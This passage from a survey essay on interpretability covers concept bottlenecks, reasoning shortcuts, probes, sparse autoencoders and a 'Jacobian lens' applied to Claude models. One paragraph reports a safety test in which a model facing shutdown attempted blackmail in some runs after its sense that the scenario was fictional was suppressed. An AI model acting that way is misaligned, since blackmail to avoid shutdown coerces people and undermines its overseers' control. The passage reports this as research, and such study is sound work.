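This is a modest gain, and the learned graph is less explicit than parent(Homer, Bart). It shows that whiskers and tails go together, but we can't tell from a single number whether one is part of the other, causes it or merely accompanies it. The mixed score for "tail" is also harder to interpret than the original, since it no longer depends only on whether the photograph seems to show a tail.

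In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) want to build a whole system around a graph of concepts. They hope to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task about as well as a person, and they don't argue that the graph would be easier to inspect. Each item in the graph is a vector of attributes, and links connect the dog Rover to "dog" and "dog" to "animal". They object that the vectors in language models reflect which words occur together rather than features of the world, have the same length for every concept, and don't change while people use the model.

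Voss works for Aigo.ai, which develops such a system, and the tests are the developers' own. In the first, a million searches took 0.45 seconds in Aigo's graph and 747 seconds in Neo4j, an existing graph database. In the second, the experimenters gave three systems 419 simple statements, including corrections to earlier ones, and asked 737 questions about them. Aigo answered 88.9% correctly and Claude 2 answered 35.3%. GPT-4 scored under 1%, and Voss and Jovanović describe it as unable to perform the test. These language models date from 2023, and the second test measured only memory for stated facts. Neither test required anyone to work out from the graph why the system gave an answer.

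In 2021, Eric Drexler proposed a compromise in which the nodes of a graph carry vectors. The links would make the relations explicit, while the vectors could hold detail that no single word captures. The proposal did not include a test of the design. Someone reading such a graph would still have to find out what the vectors mean.

### Making logic learnable

Learning the rules themselves is also hard. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a classical rule is either satisfied or not, and a small adjustment usually doesn't change which. Builders of *neurosymbolic* models, which combine neural networks with logic, often solve this by allowing values between "true" and "false".

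Graf and Emami tried this with controllers for heating and cooling in simulated buildings. An ordinary decision tree is easy to read because each step compares one quantity with one threshold, such as whether the electricity price is above a certain level. In the learnable version, each step compares a weighted mixture of all the quantities with a threshold and produces a probability.

They also use networks whose logical gates can change during training. For example, a gate that starts as "cold and rainy" might be trained on cold days both with and without rain, learn to ignore the rain, and come to mean just "cold". Readers must then check the weights to find out what "and" means in the rule. Graf and Emami summarise the trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable".

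### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Keeping a rule exact doesn't ensure that its concepts have the right meaning. In many neurosymbolic models, a neural network extracts concepts from the input and a logical component applies rules that people wrote. Developers usually train these models on the final labels alone, because concept labels are expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

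Their main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still stop whenever it should. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also ignore pedestrians.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a smaller example. A model sees two images, each of a 0 or a 1. The label is c1 XOR c2, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The model has this rule from the start and only has to learn to read the digits. Suppose it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

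| True digits | True label | Digits as the model reads them | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Inverting one digit changes the label, and inverting the other changes it back. A model that inverts both digits therefore has the same training loss as the correct one. More images won't help, because the table already covers every combination. If the label were the sum c1 + c2, the inverted model would compute 2 for a pair of zeros, and training would correct the mistake.

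Each of the four possible pairs of digits has two readings that give the right label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get every label right, and only one of them reads all the digits correctly. With three digits and a label for whether the number of ones is odd, each of the eight combinations has four such readings. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) counts 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways to get every label right. If the original digits must be recoverable from the model's concepts, 4! × 4! = 576 remain, 575 of them wrong.

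Models learn these solutions in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model on the three-digit task, with every combination in the training data, until they had 30 models of each kind that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of these models had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the models learned one.

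### How far the remedies go

Restricting the network to read each digit separately eliminated the shortcuts in both of those tasks. If the network treats all digits alike, it can't invert just two of the three, and inverting all three turns an odd number of ones into an even number. But the restriction doesn't help with the XOR of two digits, where inverting both leaves every label correct.

Labels for some of the concepts can settle that case. If the network reads each image in the same way, a single image labelled "0" rules out the inversion. Harder tasks need more, as Marconato and colleagues found when they trained models to add pairs of digits by reading each digit separately, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. With some concept labels, the three kinds of model had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) of 85–99 on the sums but only 0.1, 0.2 and 21.5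 on the digits. Adding a penalty for using some digits much more often than others raised the digit scores to 88 and 99 for two kinds, but only to 42 for the third.

Builders can also train a model on several tasks that share concepts. Suppose the two-digit model must predict c1 AND c2 as well as c1 XOR c2. AND is 0 for a pair of zeros and 1 for a pair of ones, so a model that inverts the digits now makes mistakes. A model that looks at both images together could still read 0, 1 as 1, 0, because neither label depends on the order. In an experiment with handwritten digits, models that learned only addition scored about zero on the digits, models that learned only multiplication scored 38–78, and models that learned both scored 98 or more. The improvement depends on having a second task that distinguishes concepts the first does not.

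Results on real driving scenes were less encouraging. The task had 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and four possible actions. A model trained only on the actions scored 71 on actions and 39 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised its concept score to 61 but lowered its action score to 68. A bottleneck model with concept labels, some additional unnamed concepts and no logical rules scored 62 on concepts and 71 on actions. The improvement in concept scores seems to come from the labels, with the rules adding little. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* still lists finding effective remedies that need little labelling as an open problem.

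This objection applies less to relational bottlenecks, because their builders train them on labelled atoms. A version with only five labelled examples for each concept scored 98 on rock-paper-scissors and 91 on the Tower of Hanoi. But Barbiero and colleagues call these labels crucial for aligning the model's concepts with human ones. Explicit relations make it possible to state a rule, but they don't determine what its terms refer to.

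### Names as translations

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) treats interpretation as translation. A person can run a model and translate its output into human terms, or translate its inputs or concepts first and do the reasoning themselves. On this account, the model is interpretable to that person if both routes always lead to the same conclusion.

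Their example is a model that decides whether a digit is even and whose concepts have Latin names. For an image of a 0, the concept "unum" is on, "nulla" is off, and the output is "par", the Latin for "even". A dictionary translates "unum" as "one", so a reader would conclude that the model mistook the digit for a one and still classified it as even. But if the reader translates "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one", the model's reasoning is correct. This translation is sound because it matches each concept to the digits it covers, although the names suggest a different one. Exchanging the names of the two digits would also fix the XOR example.

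Researchers can look for a translation between a network's concepts and human ones after training, for instance by using a probe to match each concept to its closest human counterpart and renaming it after that counterpart. They can also fix the translation in advance by training the concepts on human labels. Either way, they need evidence about which things each concept covers, because more than one translation is consistent with the correct outputs.

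In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call a user's ability to predict the outputs "essential (but not enough)". The model's "red" must also mean what the user means by "red", and the model must be of a kind the user can reason about. A relational rule would fail the last condition for someone who can reason only with weighted sums, even if every concept in it had the right name.

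## The case for reading concepts out of trained networks

Other researchers think that capable networks don't need named slots, because ordinary training already gives them concepts much like ours. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic describes what it found inside its Claude language models as "reminiscent of our own minds". On this view, the concepts are distributed across the network, and researchers have to find them. Reading them out leaves the network unchanged, so nobody has to label concepts before training or accept the loss of accuracy that Guide Labs saw in its strict bottleneck.

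Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, make this argument for image networks. Biologists must study organisms without redesigning them first, and Stevens and colleagues want methods that work on existing networks in the same way. They also want investigators to be able to identify concepts inside a network, change them, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, sets out similar steps: locate a concept, verify that it influences the model's behaviour, and translate it into a form people can understand.

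### Starting from a human concept

Some methods start with a human concept and look for it in the network. An early example is Network Dissection, introduced by David Bau and colleagues in 2017. A unit in an image network often responds separately at each position in the picture, so its activity forms a map. Network Dissection compares this map with outlines people have drawn around objects. It measures the overlap by intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, and names each unit after the concept it overlaps most.

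This works best if each concept has its own unit. If "dog" is a pattern over many units, there may be no single unit that overlaps well with dogs. A polysemantic unit also gets only one name, even though it responds to several things. A linear probe avoids the first problem by using all the units at once. It multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the concept is present if the total exceeds a threshold.

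The probe's weights also form a direction in activation space. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues called this direction a *concept activation vector* and used it to test whether a concept matters to a network's output. Their method is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an experimenter would take these steps:

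1. Collect pictures of striped things and pictures of other things.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary (its *normal vector*), pointing towards the striped side.
5. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate the derivative of the zebra score along this vector. The derivative tells how the score would respond to a small step in the "striped" direction.
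6. Find the share of zebra photographs for which the derivative is positive.

The fifth step uses the *gradient*, a list of how fast the zebra score changes with each number in the activation. In a layer with two units, the vector for "striped" might be (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one photograph (0.5, 0.25). The derivative is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, so more stripes would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (−0.5, 0.5), the derivative is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so more stripes would lower the score slightly.

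If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. To interpret this number, the experimenter repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones. A score of 0.8 is good evidence that the "striped" direction matters if the resulting vectors score between 0.45 and 0.55, but hardly any evidence if their scores range from 0.2 to 0.85.

Even a significant TCAV score counts only the sign of the derivative, so a photograph in which stripes barely affect the result counts as much as one in which they decide it. Stevens and colleagues go further and object that TCAV reveals correlations but can't establish that a concept drives the network's decisions. This is a little harsh, because the derivative comes from the network's own computation and does predict the effect of a small change to its activations in the "stripes" direction. The bigger worry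 is that this change may add something other than stripes.

Schut examined this problem with artificial pictures of coloured and patterned shapes. As red things and triangles occurred together more often in the pictures, their concept vectors became entangled, which raised the TCAV score of "red" for the class of striped triangles. A reader could easily conclude from that score that redness itself mattered, when some of the effect came from triangles.

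### What an accurate probe may have learned

Researchers usually judge a probe by how often it is right about new examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show why this isn't enough. They probed ResNet50, a standard image network, for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. Each probe learned from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

They then trained probes without any pictures of the object. For "horse", they ran the ordinary probe on pictures without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other pictures without horses, then tested it on real horses. Across all 148 concepts, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the second kind kept about three-quarters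 of the ordinary probes' margin over chance.

The two kinds of probe had also learned similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some false alarms for "horse" may show animals that look like horses, in which case the second probe learned part of the right concept. But pictures generated to match the vectors suggest that the probes also respond to scenery. The ordinary probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

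Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement to use alongside ordinary accuracy:

- **Hard accuracy.** They replace the background of each test picture with a random one. A probe for "horse" that relies on grass should now do badly.
- **Segmentation score.** They calculate how much each part of the picture adds to the probe's prediction, then find the share that comes from inside the object's outline. If the horse adds 3 and the grass adds 7, the score is 30%.
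- **Augmentation robustness.** They flip the picture, remove its colour, add noise or change its background, and measure how much of the resulting change in the activation lies along the concept vector. Ideally none of it does, since a flipped horse is still a horse.

They also tried other ways of training probes. One kind learned to match the outlines of the objects, and some versions gave each feature the same weight wherever it appeared in the picture:

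| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The standard probe has the best or nearly the best accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it barely beats guessing when the background no longer helps. Some of the drop may occur because a horse pasted onto a random scene is an unusual input for the network. Even so, the probes with the lowest accuracy on ordinary pictures lost the least, so ranking probes by that accuracy would favour the wrong ones. Training on outlines isn't a general solution, because people have to draw them and concepts such as "greyscale" have no location in the picture to outline.

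Robustness is less informative, because even a random vector would score close to 1 out of 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to each other. The standard probe scored 0.938 when the background changed, which is higher than its hard accuracy but no better than a random vector could do.

The vectors can still capture something about a concept. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested a "dog" vector on all 1,000 of the network's classes, a small step along it raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while the scores of most other classes rose only about half the time. In several late layers, however, dog breeds did not clearly stand out, even though concepts are usually easier to separate there. Choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate may therefore lead to a worse match.

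### Starting from the activations

Probes can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations instead and learns a dictionary of features without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature levels *f*, and its decoder uses that list to build *x̂*, an approximation of *x*:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

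W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of fixed amounts that the network adds or subtracts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the levels in f)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features.

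The bird example with two units shows how this can undo superposition. Suppose the dictionary has learned three directions: (0.6, 0.8) for "red throat", (0.8, −0.6) for "webbed feet" and (1, 0) for "in flight". A flying bird with a red throat and no webbed feet produces the activation (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (1.6, 0.8). The measurements along the three directions are 1.6, 0.8 and 1.6, so the bird seems to have slightly webbed feet. If the encoder measures along the same directions and subtracts 0.8 from each result, the levels become 0.8, 0 and 0.8, which removes the false reading for webbed feet.

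The decoder then rebuilds the activation as 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (1.28, 0.64). The squared error is 0.32² + 0.16² = 0.128. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, and the total loss is 0.288. Removing the false feature leaves the levels of the two correct features at 0.8, slightly below their true value of 1.

Investigators must choose λ and the size of the dictionary. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes each activation easier to read but less accurately rebuilt. A small dictionary might have one feature for all seabirds, while a larger one might have separate features for gulls, terns and puffins. The concepts an SAE finds therefore depend partly on its settings, and Shani's complaint that they also change between training runs applies here.

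Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on image networks. To test a feature, they encode an activation, change that feature's level and decode the result. They then add back whatever the SAE did not reconstruct, so that its errors don't affect the comparison, and pass the sum to the part of the network that produces the output. In the bird example, the error is (1.6, 0.8) − (1.28, 0.64) = (0.32, 0.16). Setting "red throat" to zero leaves (0.8, 0) from the decoder, and adding the error gives (1.12, 0.16). If the network uses the feature, the scores of red-throated species should fall.

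They report that changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. In a task where the network labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the other labels. Unlike measuring overlap with labelled pictures, these experiments test the concept's role in the network.

### Giving the features names

An SAE's features come without names, so researchers usually name one by looking at the examples that activate it most. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach. It does not respond to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, so "Brazil" is a better name for it than "South America".

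They then looked for a similar feature in DINOv2, a network trained on pictures alone. One feature was active on the Brazilian pictures, but the pictures that activated it most in a large collection showed lamps. They would have misnamed it if they had tested it only on Brazilian pictures. They found no country features in DINOv2 and suggest that CLIP learned such concepts from its captions. This fits the idea that networks acquire human-like concepts from human writing, but it also means that networks trained on other material may have fewer of them.

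Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have automated the job. They show a language model some examples that activate a feature and some that don't, and ask it to describe the difference. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with new examples and check how well the model predicts which ones activate the feature.

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) adapted this score from work on language models to test descriptions of image features, using artificial faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. On a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect, the best methods scored 67 for faces, 70 for tissue and 71 for satellite images. The descriptions are therefore informative, but they often fail to predict when a feature will be active.

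The describing model doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the experimenters gave it directions from probes for known features of the artificial faces, its descriptions scored 85–88, about the same as the true labels. SAE features may be harder to describe because they don't match any concept that fits in a short phrase.

The choice of examples also matters, because a feature's strongest examples can suggest a different concept from the one it usually tracks. One feature for weakly stained tissue was strongest on empty slides, which have very little stain but no tissue either. For the tissue and satellite images, descriptions based on the most extreme examples scored about 64 and 65, some six points below the best results from a wider range of examples.

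### Reading words from a language model

In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on one of its larger language models, Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature far above its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The experiment is evidence that features can affect what a model writes, but such an extreme setting is a poor guide to how the model normally uses them.

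Anthropic's current work takes a different route. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, calculates how a small change in the activation at one layer would affect the scores of possible words, both at that point in the text and later. (A Jacobian is a table of such effects.) Because the effects depend on the text, the method averages them over 1,000 prompts:

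J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final activation into word scores gives one vector for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vector for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some point. TCAV also uses derivatives, but it applies them to a direction that came from human examples, whereas this method gets the directions from the derivatives and labels each one with its token.

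The experimenters read an activation by listing the words whose vectors match it best. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens readings of the middle layers include "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model uses this concept, researchers swap it for another. If the activation measures 0.9 for "spider" and 0.1 for "ant", they exchange the two numbers and leave everything else unchanged. The model then answers "6", the number of legs an ant has. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

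To test whether the "spider" vector simply contains a bit of "8", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the unstated concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect in layers about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before the number of legs.

A model can also use one concept to answer several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often where the original concept had been weak in the lens readings, so the lens may not have found how the model stores numbers.

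### When a concept affects the output

The lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations but have an outsized effect on its reasoning. To show this, Gurnee and colleagues also built a probe for each unstated concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each probe's vector into a combination of a few lens vectors, which explained roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

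Swapping only the lens part gave the intended new answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the experimenters held the relevant lens readings fixed. Most of a probe's vector can therefore be associated with the concept but contribute little to this kind of reasoning.

A concept that plays the expected role in one task may not play it in another. The experimenters gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French". Asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so someone who only read the concepts couldn't have told which tasks depended on it.

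Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the prompts with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. The researchers conclude that these concepts are necessary for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic tasks, though they say they can't predict which kind a new task will be.

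A safety experiment shows how reading concepts could help someone inspect a model. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that the same executive planned to shut it down. Early in the scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the experimenters removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words, it did so in 13. The model's written reasoning had already identified the scenario as a test in 71% of the unmodified runs, so the lens wasn't the only way to discover this. The lens mainly let the experimenters remove the concept and see what changed.

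### What the lens leaves out

The experiments are better evidence about the role a concept plays than about the cases it covers. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "ocean" and "submarine", so a reading of "whale" does not establish that the text mentioned one. About 25 lens vectors are active at a time, but many describe the same topic. In lists of unrelated words, only around six of the words already read were present at once.

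Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and their commentary provides some independent support (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The work was inspired by a theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, see close parallels with it but also important differences, such as the brain's use of feedback loops to sustain a thought.

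Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They also do not claim that monitoring the lens readings would catch every harmful plan. A behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass these concepts, as continuing a Spanish passage did. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readings from later layers.

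The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. The reader also has to infer how concepts are related, such as that spiders have eight legs from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". Gurnee and colleagues think the model may connect its concepts in ways that the lens can't show.

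## The case that an explicit format does not make a model easier to interpret

Whether builders name a concept before training or researchers name a direction afterwards, someone has to check that the name fits. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this check is the core of interpretability. In his view, models made of logical rules or probabilities look clearer than neural networks only because their parts already have human-written labels.

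### The sprinkler diagram

Wentworth's example is a diagram of five variables with arrows between them, in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect. The season influences both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. In this kind of model, called a *Bayesian network*, the probability of each variable depends on the variables whose arrows point to it.

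Suppose it rains on half of spring days, the sprinkler runs on one day in ten regardless of the rain, and either one always wets the sidewalk. The sidewalk stays dry with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it is wet with probability 0.55.

Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe how well he sleeps. The season influences his room's temperature and how much he exercises, both affect his sleep, and his sleep affects how productive he is the next day. The 0.55 is now the probability of a good night's sleep, and the arithmetic hasn't changed. The arithmetic would also stay the same if the labels were random strings of letters, although nobody could then tell what the model was about.

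Nothing in the mathematics ties the variable called "rain" to rain. Someone with only the unlabelled diagram would need to compare each variable with events in the world. Wentworth sees this as the same problem researchers face with a neural network unit that might detect trees. He suggests labels can even do harm, because people who see the word "sprinkler" think they know what the variable means. The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights is an example, since its rule is correct and readable but its concepts are wrong.

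An explicit model should be compared with a neural network that can do the same things. A person can write down five variables and say what each one represents in the world, but a Bayesian network as capable as a large neural network might need billions. Its builders would have to let it learn most of them from data, and the learned variables would not come with names. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) similarly argues that the apparent inscrutability of today's models has little to do with deep learning itself.

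Even correct labels may not help much in a large model. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose one predicts diabetes from two blood glucose tests that nearly always agree, with a weight of 3 on the first and −1 on the second. A high result on the second test usually comes with a high result on the first, so together they raise the score, but someone reading the weights might think that a high result on the second is a good sign. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) argues that with thousands or millions of inputs that overlap like this, it isn't clear that deep networks are harder to interpret than linear models.

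### What structure adds

Many commenters on Wentworth's post thought he went too far. One objection is that the labels in a hand-built model have real meaning. An engineer might take "season" from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, and can check each connection separately. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts all its parts together to improve the final answer. A unit that begins as a copy of the valve sensor may start to draw on other information. That could make the network more reliable when the sensor breaks, but people could no longer use the unit to tell whether the valve was open.

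The arrows also limit what a variable can mean. If someone removed the five labels from the sprinkler diagram, there would be 120 ways to put them back. Only two of these agree with what people know about weather and sidewalks, because "rain" and "sprinkler" are the only labels that can be swapped without making an arrow wrong. The labels from the sleep example would fit the arrows too, so the structure narrows down the meanings but doesn't determine them.

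Another objection is that probabilistic models and neural networks differ in interpretability only in degree. A commenter on the post asks how many unlabelled numbers each kind of model needs for the same task. If a probabilistic model needs five and a neural network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the network less interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't read either. Another commenter doubts that probabilistic models would usually be much smaller. They can be much smaller when the modeller already understands the process, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that there is little to learn beyond a simple pattern.

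The more candidates there are, the more labelled examples an investigator needs to find a match. Suppose the investigator has weather records for ten days and wants to know which of the five variables stands for rain. A variable that is on half the time and has nothing to do with rain has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten records. In a model with 33,000 such variables, about 32 would match by chance. With twenty days of records, probably none would.

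In a layer with 512 units, every direction in the space is a candidate match for a human concept. For almost any 100 photographs, some direction will perfectly separate the two labeled groups, even if people assign the labels at random. A perfect fit therefore means little until the investigator tests the direction on new photographs. Explicit slots make the search much easier, even when nobody has named them.

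People can also learn from how the parts of a model combine before they know what the parts mean. A programmer might recognise a Fourier transform, a standard way to split a signal into frequencies, in someone else's code and replace it with a library version without knowing what the signal represents. If researchers discovered that a neural network reached its answers by Bayesian inference on a huge diagram, they would consider it major progress even if the variables had no names. People who build a Bayesian network know from the start that it works this way.

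Some of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. Suppose an engineer writes a tree detector that looks for green pixels. One commenter calls it interpretable, because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in autumn. On Wentworth's definition, it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't detect trees, so the label is wrong even if a reader knows exactly how the detector works.

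Other commenters worry that both kinds of model will be unreadable at the size needed for advanced AI. Nobody could understand a diagram with a billion variables, even if each one came with an accurate description several paragraphs long. One commenter guessed that turning a neural network into such a diagram would close only 0.1–0.5% of the gap between current understanding and what people would need before trusting the model with critical decisions. People can understand some very large explicit models, such as game engines and epidemic simulators, one part at a time, but people designed those parts, whereas the models in dispute would learn theirs from data.

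Wentworth is right that an explicit format doesn't make a variable stand for the thing its label names. But he goes too far in treating accurate labels as the whole of interpretability, because someone inspecting a model also needs to know how its concepts are related and what effect they have. In Steerling-8B's last step, that person can calculate exactly how much a concept adds to a word's score, whatever the concept means.

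His relabelling argument also applies better to a finished model than to the way people build one. Swapping the names "hooked bill" and "red breast" on a finished bottleneck model does not change its output, but swapping those labels in the training data changes what the slots learn.

### Concept cones

Researchers name the concepts in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) before training it, but usually name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) afterward. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) argue in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that both methods learn the same kind of geometric object, a *concept cone*. Both give each concept a direction in activation space and a level, zero or higher, for how strongly it is present. The cone is the set of all points that can be reached by adding up the directions in amounts of zero or more.

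Suppose an SAE for the two-unit bird classifier has learned the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its cone is the wedge between these two arrows. A bottleneck concept with direction (0.8, 0.4) lies inside the wedge, because half of each arrow adds up to it:

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.4)

The SAE can therefore reproduce this concept, although neither of its features matches it alone. The direction (0.8, −0.6) lies outside the wedge, because reaching it would require a negative amount of the second arrow.

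Bottleneck models and SAEs differ in how training determines the cone. A bottleneck model's directions are trained to match human labels and help with the task, while an SAE's are trained to rebuild activations using few features at a time. The two also differ in that a bottleneck model uses its directions only to measure concepts and never rebuilds the activation from them.

Rocchi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same image networks and compared them with several measures:

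- **Coverage** is the share of the bottleneck directions, measured by squared length, that combinations of SAE features can reproduce.
- **R²** measures how well weighted sums of the SAE's feature levels predict the bottleneck's concept scores, with 1 for a perfect prediction.
- **F1** compares the most active concepts in each photograph. The experimenters replace each of the 20 most active SAE features with the bottleneck concept it correlates with best, then check the result against the bottleneck's own top 20.
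- **Average correlation** measures how closely individual SAE features resemble bottleneck concepts, both in their directions and in the photographs that activate them.

They also tested SAEs with random weights and no training. For ResNet-50, the results on a set of bird photographs and on ImageNet, a much broader collection, were as follows:

| SAE and photographs | Coverage | R² | F1 | Average correlation |
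|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, birds | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Untrained, birds | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Trained, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Untrained, ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The trained SAE reached an R² of 0.96, but an untrained one reached 0.85 on the same photographs. Training made a bigger difference on ImageNet. The untrained SAEs also had much higher coverage than the trained ones, probably because random arrows point in many different directions. In two dimensions, combinations of three arrows spaced evenly around a circle can reach every point in the plane, whatever the arrows stand for. Rocchi and colleagues therefore advise against relying on coverage alone.

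The other two measures, F1 and average correlation, were low throughout. Across six kinds of SAE and three image networks, R² on the bird photographs ranged from 0.69 to 0.98, while F1 stayed below 0.14. Most of the information in the bottleneck's concepts is therefore present in the SAE's features, but it is spread over many of them. The average correlation is low partly because it includes every SAE feature, and many of those would not be expected to match any concept on the bottleneck's list.

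Allowing more SAE features to be active at once raised coverage, R² and F1, but made the individual directions less similar to the bottleneck's. As Wentworth would expect, explicit concepts don't need a special geometry, but training on human labels still selects directions that an SAE rarely finds as single features.

### Natural abstractions

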